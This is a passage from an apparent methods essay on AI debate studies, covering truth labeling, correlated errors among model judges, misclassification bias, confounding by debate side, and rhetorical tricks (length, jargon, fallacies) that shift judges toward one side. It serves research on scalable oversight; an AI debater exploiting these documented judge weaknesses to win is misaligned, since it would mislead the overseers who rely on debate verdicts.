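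Annotators can also agree in a pilot and apply different standards later. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people labeled whether sources supported the claims in AI search answers. They agreed on 87.8% of 49 claims, considered this sufficient, and labeled the rest separately. With so few claims, the true rate could plausibly be from about 76% to 94%. Three model judges later agreed with one annotator 90.1% to 95.0% of the time and with the other only 80.4% to 90.2%. Some of this gap may exist because the annotators labeled different claims, but the researchers attribute part of it to borderline claims that one annotator was willing to accept.

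### Models make the same mistakes

Recent studies have found that the mistakes of different language models overlap heavily, so using several as annotators does not provide fully independent opinions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

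Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a task closer to truth labeling. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first entailed the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs, the correct answer was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, r, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

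n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With nine models as judges and a correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges (n_eff) is about 2.2. The majority vote was 72.0% accurate, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. A simulation of judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

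Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed. Still, it is concerning that when all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers were "contradiction", although that was the correct answer for only 16.5% of the pairs. In a debate study, the equivalent mistake is labeling a claim false when the reference supports it or leaves it open.

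Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was 91% to 93% accurate on one standard dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The correlation between these models' errors and those of smaller open-weight models was only 0.07, so a mixed group provided more independent evidence. However, the mixed group of eleven was 91.5% accurate by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

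Shared errors can also concentrate on the rare label. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models judged whether other models' outputs were valid. They unanimously accepted 58% of the valid outputs, but they unanimously rejected only 2% of the invalid ones and unanimously accepted 26% of them. Models that behaved this way on debate claims would agree that most true claims were true, but they would also agree that many false claims were true. Adding more models to the vote may not reveal these shared errors.

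Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find errors that the judges share. In a debate study, planted errors could supply some of these labels if people also check a sample of natural claims.

### A labeling protocol

A debate study could measure and settle disagreements in five steps:

1. Run a pilot on transcripts that won't be part of the final data.
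2. Write down the rules and stop changing them before the main labeling begins.
3. Have two annotators label the same claims independently.
4. Adjudicate the disagreements, meaning that a third person decides them after reading the evidence.
5. Report agreement before adjudication, and report separately what adjudication changed.

The pilot should include a search for counterexamples to the annotation rules. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues did this with professional fact-checkers, who proposed rules, found counterexamples and tested several versions. They dropped a category for trivial claims because deciding which claims are trivial could be political. Some annotators might call "The EU is made up of 27 countries" trivial, while others would treat it as a claim about the law. Examples in the final instructions should come from the pilot or be invented. *Argument Collapse* replaced its original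 examples because some came from the debates it was about to analyze.

Annotators should work independently, without seeing each other's labels, a model's suggestions or the official answer to the debate question. The people who label truth also shouldn't see whether a claim survived, and those who code survival shouldn't see the truth labels. Otherwise, an annotator who saw that the judge had rejected a claim might be more inclined to call it false.

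If double-labeling every claim is too expensive, researchers can draw a random sample and add claims that a first pass marked false. If four-fifths of claims are true, a random sample of 49 would contain only about ten false ones. Adding false claims makes agreement on them easier to estimate, but it changes the mix of true and false claims and tends to raise kappa. The researchers should weight the counts back to the original mix before calculating an overall figure. To estimate that figure's uncertainty, they should resample whole debates, because claims from the same debate aren't independent.

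During adjudication, the third person should see both annotators' reasons and cite the passage that settles the verdict. They should also review a random sample of claims on which the annotators agreed, because reviewing only disagreements would miss mistakes that both made. Schlichtkrull and colleagues used a stricter procedure when building their dataset. If two annotators reached different verdicts, new annotators gathered evidence and judged the claim again, and the researchers discarded it if the verdicts still differed. Discarding these claims gives a cleaner dataset for training a fact-checker, but in a debate study it could remove the claims that debaters found hardest to refute. It is better to mark claims that remain in dispute as unresolved and calculate D with and without them.

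For the 100 claims above, the report before adjudication would contain the full two-by-two table, raw agreement of 0.90, kappa of 0.44, and agreement of 0.94 on "true" and 0.50 on "false". Suppose the adjudicator then decides that six of the ten disputed claims are false. The final dataset would have 11 false claims, and the adjudicator would have decided six of them. It would be wrong to report these final labels as perfect agreement between the annotators.

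## How wrong labels weaken, create or reverse a link between truth and survival

Some truth labels will still be wrong after adjudication. Their effect on D, the survival rate of true claims minus that of false ones, depends more on which claims are mislabeled than on how many. Errors unrelated to survival usually make D look smaller. Errors concentrated among the claims that survived, or among those that didn't, can create a difference where there is none or reverse a real one.

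Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare disease rates between people they have classified, sometimes wrongly, as exposed or unexposed to a hazard. In a debate study, the truth label takes the place of exposure and survival takes the place of disease. *Information bias*, a chapter from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), calls classification errors non-differential if they are equally common among people with and without the disease, and differential if they are not. The debate equivalent of differential error is outcome-dependent label error, where the error rate differs between claims that survived and claims that didn't.

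A labeler's sensitivity is the share of true claims it marks true, and its specificity is the share of false claims it marks false. Each of the three cases below uses 1,000 hypothetical claims, of which 700 are true.

### Random slips make the difference smaller

Suppose 60% of true claims and 40% of false claims survive, so D is 20 percentage points. The annotator sometimes misreads a date or clicks the wrong box, and has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 whether or not the claim survived.

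| Claims | Number | Labeled true | Labeled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, survived | 420 | 378 | 42 |
| True, did not survive | 280 | 252 | 28 |
| False, survived | 120 | 36 | 84 |
| False, did not survive | 180 | 54 | 126 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 720 | 280 |
| Share that survived | 54.0% | 57.5% | 45.0% |

The observed difference is 12.5 points instead of 20 because each labeled group mixes true and false claims. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of claims labeled true that are true, is 630 of 720, or 0.875. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of claims labeled false that are false, is 210 of 280, or 0.75.

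Let t be the real survival rate of true claims and f that of false ones. Since the slips have nothing to do with survival, true claims survive at rate t in both labeled groups, and false claims at rate f:

survival rate of claims labeled true = PPV × t + (1 − PPV) × f

survival rate of claims labeled false = (1 − NPV) × t + NPV × f

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

observed D = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (t − f)

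In this case the factor is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625, which turns 20 points into 12.5.

The factor also depends on the mix of claims. If 900 of the 1,000 claims were true and the annotator was equally accurate, the factor would fall to 0.40 and the observed difference to 8 points. The annotator would mark 160 claims false, and 90 of those would be true. Marking every false claim correctly (a specificity of 1) would raise the factor only to 0.53, but marking every true claim correctly (a sensitivity of 1) would raise it to 0.97. When false claims are rare, an annotator should therefore be cautious about marking a claim false. IARC gives equivalent advice for hazards that few people encounter: avoid classifying unexposed people as exposed, even if that means missing some who were exposed.

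A study of smoking and bladder cancer in Spain, which IARC describes, may show weakening in real data. Interviewers rated the quality of each interview. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of disease in smokers and non-smokers, was 3.2 in the poor interviews and 7.7 in the best ones. Unsatisfactory interviews were about as common among patients (9%) as in the comparison group (7%), so the errors were plausibly non-differential. But the two estimates are imprecise, and their confidence intervals overlap.

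A consistently harsh annotator also weakens D. If the annotator marks all the false claims and 30% of the true ones as false, 210 true claims end up in the false group, and the 20-point difference shrinks to 11.8 points. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives an example of a consistent error that hardly changes the slope of a regression, because it adds the same amount to every measurement on a continuous scale. That example doesn't apply to yes-or-no labels, which can't shift by a constant amount.

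### Errors that follow the verdict create a difference

In the second case, truth makes no difference to survival, and half of all claims survive. The labeler is lenient toward survivors, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.6, and harsh toward the rest, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. (The counts are expected averages, so some include half a claim.)

| Claims | Number | Labeled true | Labeled false |
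|---|---|---|---|
| True, survived | 350 | 332.5 | 17.5 |
| True, did not survive | 350 | 280 | 70 |
| False, survived | 150 | 60 | 90 |
| False, did not survive | 150 | 15 | 135 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 687.5 | 312.5 |
| Share that survived | 50.0% | 57.1% | 34.4% |

True claims now seem to survive 22.7 points more often than false ones, though the real difference is zero. A researcher couldn't detect this from overall accuracy, since about 84% of the labels are correct both here and in the previous case. Assuming that the labeling errors were random would make the estimate worse, because the researcher would then divide 22.7 by the weakening factor, 0.61, and report a real difference of 37 points.

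This pattern could easily arise if annotators saw the verdict. Uneven effort can be enough to cause it, even without prejudice against rejected claims. IARC describes interviewers who believe that asbestos causes a disease and so question patients about asbestos exposure more deeply than they question healthy people. Similarly, an annotator who checks rejected claims carefully and skims the others will miss more falsehoods among the surviving claims.

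Hiding the verdict prevents that, but the same pattern can arise when the labeler and the judge both favor fluent claims. Suppose half of the true claims and half of the false ones are fluent, and the rest are plainly worded.

| | Fluent claims | Plain claims |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate, whether true or false | 80% | 20% |
| Labeler's sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Labeler's specificity | 0.50 | 1.00 |

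These figures produce the same counts as the previous table, though the labeler never saw a verdict. The link disappears if researchers compare only fluent claims with each other, because 80% of them survive under either label. That comparison requires a record of which claims are fluent.

Irrelevant cues can change a model's labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that prestige cues shifted models' annotations by 12 to 13 points and changes in context shifted them by 69 to 85 points. It warns that such errors can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship. These annotations were for research on business strategy, so the effects could differ considerably in size for debate claims. *JABER* (2026) lists response length and presentation order among the influences on model judges, and either could also sway a debate judge.

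### High accuracy doesn't prevent it

Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, point out that ignoring label errors can seriously bias an analysis even when more than 90% of the labels are correct. They express the bias in the equation being solved as the average, across items, of each label's error multiplied by how much the calculation would change if that label flipped. For D, the effect of flipping a label depends on whether the claim survived, so errors that go one way for survivors and the other way for the rest add up instead of canceling.

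Suppose again that half of all claims survive regardless of truth. The labeler makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 claims. It labels 40 false claims that survived as true, and 40 true claims that failed as false. Its accuracy is 92%, and it labels the right number of claims true, 700. But 390 of those 700 survived (56%), compared with 110 of the 300 labeled false (37%), so D appears to be 19 points when it is actually 0.

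*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives a similar result for studies that replace human participants with language models. If the model's answers are too high by δ/2 for one group and too low by δ/2 for another of the same size, the errors average to zero, but the estimated difference between the groups shifts by δ. In the example above, 70% of claims are true among both the survivors and the rest, but the labeler marks 78% of survivors and 62% of the rest as true, so δ is 16 points.

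### Missing evidence can reverse the difference

In the third case, as in the first, 60% of true claims and 40% of false claims survive. This time, the labeler too often labels surviving true claims as false. Its sensitivity is 0.6 and its specificity is 0.9 among survivors, compared with 0.95 and 0.7 among the other claims.

| Claims | Number | Labeled true | Labeled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, survived | 420 | 252 | 168 |
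| True, did not survive | 280 | 266 | 14 |
| False, survived | 120 | 12 | 108 |
| False, did not survive | 180 | 54 | 126 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 584 | 416 |
| Share that survived | 54.0% | 45.2% | 66.3% |

True claims have a real survival advantage of 20 points, but the labeler's errors make it look like a disadvantage of 21. Most of the change comes from the 168 surviving true claims that the labeler marked false.

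A short reference could cause this. Suppose the debaters in the bridge debate have read the full inspection report, but the annotator has only the short text. Debater A says that inspectors found cracks in four of the bridge's twelve bearings. The report confirms this, so Debater B doesn't dispute it, and the judge finds the detail convincing. The annotator can't find the number in the reference and marks the claim false, which breaks the rule that "not found" is not "false". Specific false claims are also missing from the reference, so the annotator labels most of them correctly, but for the wrong reason. Vague claims are easier to match with something in the reference, so the annotator accepts most of the true ones and too many of the false ones. If vague claims also tend to fail in debate, the errors will follow the pattern in the table.

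A labeler that knows less than the debaters could have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues studied correlated errors between language models and found that judge models underestimated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because a judge can't credit a correct answer to a question it gets wrong itself. If the labeler marks true claims false and opponents can't refute those same claims, D will be too low and may turn negative.

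*Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* (Cooper, Powers and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of silica dust and lupus in which better measurement of exposure reversed the result. Exposed workers appeared to have 0.4 times the risk of unexposed workers when researchers inferred exposure from standard job codes, but 2.9 times the risk when they used detailed job histories. Neither confidence interval included 1, the value for no effect, so each analysis would have looked conclusive alone. The comparison doesn't show which kind of error caused the reversal.

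### Small departures from random error are enough

The second and third cases use large differences in accuracy, but much smaller differences also matter. The next table uses the first case, where the real difference is 20 points, and changes only the sensitivity. Specificity stays at 0.7 for every claim.

| Sensitivity among survivors | Sensitivity among the rest | Observed difference, in points |
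|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 21.4 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 12.5 |
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 3.9 |
| 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.0 |

In the first row, a gap of ten percentage points in sensitivity cancels all the weakening and slightly exaggerates D. In the last row, the labeler makes about 55 more mistakes than in the second, all on true claims that survived, and the difference disappears. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples of the same problem from epidemiology. Weakening isn't guaranteed if errors are only approximately non-differential.

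Error rates can also be equal overall but unequal in part of the data. IARC describes how researchers checked Interphone, a study of mobile phones and brain tumors, by comparing participants' recalled phone use with phone company records. Patients and healthy participants underestimated their number of calls by about the same proportion. But for periods further back, patients seemed to overestimate their phone use, while healthy participants didn't. The check covered few people, so the result is provisional. In a debate study, a labeler could similarly be even-handed about opening claims but biased about claims from later rounds, where it has less context.

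Researchers can also calculate how strong a bias would have to be to explain a result, as VanderWeele and Li (2018) do for medical studies. In the second case, the labeler marked 78.5% of survivors and 59.0% of other claims as true, a ratio of 1.33. If truth and survival were unrelated, the labeler must have favored survivors by a ratio of at least 1.33 among the true claims, the false claims or both. Among the false claims, it marked 40% of survivors and 10% of the rest as true, a ratio of 4. If a careful check found that the ratios among true claims and among false claims were both well below 1.33, label error alone could not explain the result.

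### How often model labels change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of this problem in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 37 annotation tasks from published social science research and had 18 language models redo the labeling, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the models' labels with the one from human labels.

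The model's label is the outcome in these tests, whereas for D it defines the groups. When both variables have only two values, switching their roles doesn't change the sign of the relationship or whether it is statistically significant. Replacing the two parties with "survived" and "did not survive" turns this into a test of whether truth and survival are linked.

| Type of error | GPT-4o | Range across the 18 models |
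|---|---|---|
| Found a significant difference where human labels gave none | 26.3% | 25.7% to 32.7% |
| Missed a significant difference that human labels gave | 31.7% | 31.7% to 59.1% |
| Found a significant difference in the opposite direction | 4.3% | 4.2% to 15.7% |
| Average error in the size of differences it found correctly | 40.5% | 40.5% to 77.1% |

Baumann and colleagues combine the first three rows into an overall risk of a wrong conclusion, which is about 31% for the best models when hypotheses with and without a real difference get equal weight. This overstates how often the labels would seriously mislead someone, because it includes changes from just above the significance threshold to just below it, and errors were most common near the threshold. The opposite-direction errors are harder to dismiss. GPT-4o found a significant result for about 68% of the real differences, and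 roughly one in sixteen of those results were in the wrong direction.

These models are now old, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. Accuracy was a poor guide to the risk of a wrong conclusion, and that finding is more likely to hold for newer models than the error rates are. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on weighted F1, a common accuracy measure, but had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. On another, the score was 96% and the risk 16%. On several tasks, some models did worse than Baumann and colleagues' simulation of random errors at the same F1 scores, which suggests that the models' mistakes were related to the groups being compared. Agreement between human annotators didn't predict the risk either.

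Researchers can also get the answer they want by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. For 68.3% of the real differences, at least one combination reversed the direction. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) says that choosing a model implicitly chooses an error profile, so two studies of the same data can differ only because they used different models. A debate study should choose its labeler before anyone calculates D, and report how D changes with other labelers.

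### Errors in coding survival

Survival codes can be wrong too. Suppose a coder recognizes 90% of the claims that survived and correctly rejects 80% of those that didn't, regardless of whether they are true. With real survival rates of 60% and 40%, the coder records 62% and 48%, so D falls from 20 points to 14. The factor this time is simply the two accuracy rates added together minus one:

0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7

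PPV and NPV don't appear because these mistakes leave the groups of true and false claims intact and change only the survival rate recorded for each. If the truth labels also contain the random slips from the first case, and the two kinds of error are independent, both factors apply and D is 0.625 × 0.7 × 20, or about 8.8 points.

*Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* finds the same kind of weakening in medical studies that classify patients by whether they responded to treatment, as long as the mistakes are independent of other errors. But according to CTSpedia's *Measurement Bias*, missed outcomes leave a risk ratio unchanged if nobody records an outcome that didn't happen. If a coder misses a tenth of the survivors and makes no other mistakes, the rates become 54% and 36%. The ratio is still 1.5, but the difference falls to 18 points.

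A coder who treats true and false claims differently can raise or lower D. Matching rules that are looser for false claims, like those in DelibTrace, would make false claims look more durable than they are. A coder who could see the truth labels might instead match true claims more generously.

Using one model to label both truth and survival creates a problem that checking each label's accuracy separately can miss. Suppose truth and survival are unrelated, and half of all claims survive. The model gets both labels right for 800 of the 1,000 claims. It marks another 100 as true and surviving and the last 100 as false and not surviving, based on features unrelated to either truth or survival. Each group of 100 therefore has the same mix of claims as the whole.

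| | Coded as surviving | Coded as not surviving | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled true | 380 | 280 | 57.6% |
| Labeled false | 120 | 220 | 35.3% |

D appears to be 22.3 points. Yet the truth labels are 90% accurate for true and false claims alike, whether or not the claims survived, and the survival codes are equally accurate. Each set of errors is non-differential, but the two sets are dependent because the model tends to make both mistakes on the same claim. *A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* defines errors as independent only if the probability of each pair of codes, given the true values, is the product of the codes' separate probabilities. In the example, the model gets both the truth label and the survival code wrong for 5% of claims. If the errors were independent, it would do so for 1%.

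A halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one quality affects their ratings of others. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in models that scored essays on several traits. After removing the effects of essay quality and each judge's general strictness, it found an average correlation of 0.264 between the judges' remaining errors on different traits (range 0.15 to 0.49). When people and models used the same scoring system, no model had a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters. Giving both columns to one person may therefore be no safer than giving them to one model.

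*Classification errors distort findings in automated speech processing* (2025) describes a similar problem in recordings of children at home. A program that sorts speech by speaker sometimes mistakes a woman's voice for a child's. When a mother talks more, the program attributes more speech to both her and her child, so they can seem to respond to each other even if they don't. According to the paper, such errors can also make a positive relationship look negative, or a negative one look positive.

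Asking about truth and survival separately is a partial remedy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its model judges assess one criterion at a time, following research that recommends this to avoid halo effects. But even a model that assigns each label without seeing the other may misread an awkwardly worded claim the same way twice, so using different models or people for the two labels is safer.

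### Other exceptions to "random error only weakens"

Researchers often use the weakening rule to defend a result. For example, *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* argues that non-differential errors in measuring fluoride typically weaken the association, so the true association may be stronger than the observed one. This is reasonable when the rule's conditions hold. The errors must be non-differential and independent, there must be only two labels, and the labels must be better than chance. The rule also describes an average over many studies, not the result of any single study.

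Debate studies usually have at least three labels, because some claims are undecidable. Marking undecidable claims false can exaggerate, shrink or reverse D, even if the labeler's errors don't depend on which of those claims survived. Suppose there are 600 true claims that survive at 60%, 200 false ones that survive at 40%, and 200 undecidable ones, half of which the labeler marks false. If undecidable claims survive at only 20%, because judges want evidence, the group labeled false survives at 33.3%, and D rises from 20 points to 26.7. If they survive at 80%, because opponents can't refute them, D falls to 6.7. If they survive at 90% and the labeler marks them all false, D is −5.

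*Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* states that when only the second and third of three exposure levels are confused, the comparison between those two weakens, but comparing either one with the first can go wrong in either direction. Confusing levels can also create a false gradient, as *Non-differential underestimation may cause a threshold effect of exposure to appear* shows for exposures that people underreport. Suppose true and partly true claims both survive 60% of the time, and false claims 40%. If a labeler mixes 100 false claims in with 100 partly true ones, the group labeled partly true survives 50% of the time. Survival would then seem to decline steadily as claims become less true, when it really drops only for false ones.

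Labeling errors that weaken the link between truth and survival when claims are compared can exaggerate it when whole debates are compared. *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains why this happens when epidemiologists compare group averages. Suppose a researcher plots each debate's survival rate against its share of claims labeled true, using the accuracy rates from the first case. A debate with only true claims has 90% of them labeled true, and a debate with only false claims has 30%. The two debates differ by 100 points in their real share of true claims but by only 60 points in the share labeled true. Their survival rates still differ by 20 points, so the researcher would estimate a difference of 20 ÷ 0.6, or about 33 points, between true and false claims. This calculation assumes many claims per debate. With only a few, chance variation in the labels would lower the estimate.

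Labels that are worse than chance reverse D even when their errors are random, because PPV + NPV is then less than 1 and the weakening factor is negative. *Things Don’t Always Go as Expected* (Whitcomb and Naimi, 2020) simulates such a case for an exposure that doubles the risk of disease. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.4, the average estimated risk ratio was 0.93, which wrongly suggests that the exposure slightly reduces risk.

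They focus mainly on the role of chance. For each combination of sensitivity and specificity, they simulated 500 studies of 5,000 people and compared the estimate from the error-prone classification with the one from the true classification. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and perfect specificity, errors weakened the estimate very slightly on average but raised it in 46% of the studies, usually by a small amount. When specificity was also 0.95, errors weakened the estimate much more on average and raised it in only 3% of the studies.

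Debate studies may have far fewer than 5,000 claims, so chance can affect their results more. With 100 independent claims and the accuracy rates from the first case, about a quarter of studies would find a difference larger than the true 20 points, and about 13% would find a negative one. With perfect labels, only about 3% would find a negative difference. Claims from the same debate aren't independent, so the real risk of these errors is higher.

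This risk remains even though random errors tend to weaken D. Greenland and Gustafson (2006) argue in *Accounting for independent nondifferential misclassification does not increase certainty* that allowing for such errors doesn't make it more certain that an observed association has the right sign. The weakening formula helps explain why. Dividing by 0.625 turns an observed difference of 12.5 points with a margin of error of 22 into a difference of 20 points with a margin of 35. The estimate and its uncertainty grow by the same factor, so zero is as plausible as before.

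## How side, repetition and excluded claims distort the comparison

Even if every truth label and survival code in a study is correct, D, the survival rate of true claims minus that of false ones, can be nonzero when truth made no difference to survival. This is because true and false claims usually differ in other ways too, most obviously in which debater made them.

### True claims come mostly from one side

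In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, half come from honest debaters (those with the correct position) and half from dishonest ones. On the honest side, 90% of claims are true, compared with 50% on the dishonest side. Judges accept 70% of the honest side's claims and 40% of the dishonest side's, whether or not the claims are true.

| Side | True claims that survived | False claims that survived | D, in points |
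|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 315 of 450 (70%) | 35 of 50 (70%) | 0 |
| Dishonest | 100 of 250 (40%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 0 |
| Both | 415 of 700 (59.3%) | 135 of 300 (45.0%) | 14.3 |

Truth has no effect within either side, but the pooled figures show a 14.3-point gap between true and false claims. This gap is due to confounding, because nearly two-thirds of the true claims come from the side that judges favor, compared with a sixth of the false ones.

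The pooled figure is useful to a reader who knows only that a claim survived. Of the 550 surviving claims, 75% are true, compared with 70% of all claims, so that reader should trust the claim slightly more. But the difference comes entirely from the judges' preference for the honest side, which judge accuracy already measures.

Pooling can also reverse a real effect. Suppose the dishonest debaters mislead with accurate quotations, so that 90% of their claims are true, while the honest debaters are careless and only half of their claims are true. True claims survive 10 points more often than false ones on both sides, at 72% against 62% for the honest side and 42% against 32% for the dishonest side. When the two sides are pooled, 52.7% of true claims and 57.0% of false claims survive, so D is −4.3 points.

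### Labels inherited from the position

Researchers who know only which position is correct cannot safely label everything the honest side says true and everything the dishonest side says false.

In the first example, labeling each claim by its side would mislabel the honest side's 50 false claims and the dishonest side's 250 true ones, 300 of the 1,000 in total. D would rise to 30 points, but that is just the honest side's survival rate minus the dishonest side's, so it would be the same even if every claim the honest debaters made were false.

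### Why judges may favor a side

For *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues had four models debate 145 questions about morality and opinion. They first recorded which answer each model consistently gave when asked directly. In one format, both debaters argued each position in turn, and a weaker model judged every version. Its verdicts on the same question agreed 84.5% of the time on average, even though the debaters and their arguments changed. The researchers suggest that the judge's prior opinions played a substantial part in this.

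All four models were also more persuasive when defending the answer they had given beforehand. These questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the honest side benefits. But if models usually answer factual questions correctly when asked directly, the honest side would often have this advantage, which could make both its true and false claims more persuasive.

### Comparing within a side and a debate

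The remedy is to compare a debater's true claims with the same debater's false claims in the same debate, then average the results. One reasonable weighting gives more influence to debaters who made plenty of both:

within-side D = Σ (w × D for one debater) ÷ Σ w

w = true claims × false claims ÷ (true claims + false claims)

In the bridge debate's first round, D was −0.25 under the credited rule, only because the judge left out one of B's true claims. The judge accepted all of A's claims, true and false, so A's own D is 0. B made no false claims, so it gets a weight of zero.

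This method discards a lot of data. If each debater makes five claims, each with an independent 80% chance of being true, about a third of debaters make no false claims and drop out of the comparison. Matched pairs with planted errors avoid this problem, since the true and false versions come from the same speaker in the same debate.

Researchers should group claims by assigned side, not by who won, because they assign sides before anyone speaks, while the verdict depends partly on the claims. If debaters lose because opponents expose their falsehoods, comparing claims only among losers would hide some of the effect of truth.

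Differences between debates also matter, as the detective experiment by Liu and colleagues shows. Among judges who explained their verdicts in writing, those who relied mainly on physical evidence named the culprit correctly 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But nearly all of the first group had read one of the two easier stories. In "The Diamond Necklace", judges who cited physical evidence did much better (29 of 34 correct, against 4 of 16). In "Our Quarterback Is Missing", they did slightly worse (12 of 19, against 31 of 41). The pooled gap of 31 points does not match the result in either story, and Liu and colleagues warn that the difficulty of the stories limits what it can show.

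### Giving the same rhetoric to either side

Style can be correlated with side in the same way. If honest debaters happen to speak more fluently, a judge who prefers fluency will appear to prefer truth. The main experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids this by giving each style to the correct side as often as to the wrong one.

The researchers wrote 68 debates about four stories, with one unaltered debate and 16 altered ones per story. Each of the four styles appeared in four altered debates per story, used by the culprit's accuser in two and by the opponent in the other two. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

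The share of judges who chose the first speaker's side was 66.9% when the researchers altered that side and 49.7% when they altered the second speaker's side. Half the difference is 8.6 points, which matches the study's reported average shift toward the altered side.

| Change to one side's speeches | Shift toward that side, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
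| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single change had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people judged each one. The results support the view that these rhetorical changes work on average, but not that extra length works best. The longer speeches also contained an additional reason and more facts, so lengthening wasn't a purely stylistic change and would give the altered side more rows in a claim table.

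In the unaltered debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the researchers altered that speaker's side. Compared with these debates, all of the shift came from altering the second speaker's side. Only 72 people judged the unaltered debates, so this may be due to chance.

The shift is probably larger than ordinary rhetoric would produce in a live debate, for two reasons. First, the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed a model judge, though this selection may not be so unrealistic, since a debater trained to win would also learn which rhetoric works. Second, they rewrote one side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, even though exposing such flaws is the purpose of debate.

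Recognizing the manipulation may help judges resist it, but the evidence is weak. About 30% of the judges in altered debates correctly identified the altered side, and 48% of them chose that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. Judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, though, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who identified the altered side were also hardly any better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%).

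Each story should also be debated in both speaking orders. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to order, but they used two stories for one order and two different stories for the other, so the first speakers may just have had more plausible suspects. By contrast, Carro and colleagues, using a model as the judge, found that second speakers had a clear advantage in all but one pairing of models when they could answer the first speaker's latest argument.

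A study of D could extend the detective design by giving each side either a true or a planted false version of a claim, in plain or embellished language, and running the debate in both orders. It could then estimate the effects of truth, style, side and order separately.

### Counting claims or counting mentions

When a debater repeats a claim, D can depend on whether researchers count the claim once or every time the debater says it. Suppose there are ten true and ten false claims, and five of each survive. The debaters say each surviving false claim three times and every other claim once.

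| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct claims that survived | 5 of 10 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Mentions of claims that survived | 5 of 10 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |

D is zero when researchers count distinct claims and −25 points when they count mentions. The main estimate should use distinct claims, because repeating a claim doesn't give it another independent chance of being true or false. Counting mentions also makes the sample look larger than it is, with 30 rows for 20 claims.

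The problem is worse if survival means that a debater still asserts the claim in the last round. A first-round claim can then survive only if a debater repeats it, so survivors automatically have more mentions than the claims that disappeared.

Even when each claim is counted once, repetition may have affected the result. Among the claims that debaters said only once, five of the ten true claims survived and none of the five false ones did, so D for this group is +50 points. The totals could mean that debate filters out false claims unless a debater keeps pressing them, or that debaters repeated the other false claims because nobody had challenged them.

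Repetition can influence judgments directly. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) showed language models five simulated social media feeds that all contained the same statement. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones. Three small open-weight models gave repeated statements higher truth ratings, while GPT-5-nano showed no effect. In those three models, the increase was larger for statements they rated low when new, which suggests that repetition may help implausible claims most.

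That experiment had no opponent to challenge the repeated statement, so the effect could be quite different in a debate. Bouleimen and colleagues describe older evidence from people, a 1977 study in which students rated repeated statements as more valid than new ones, whether the statements were true or false.

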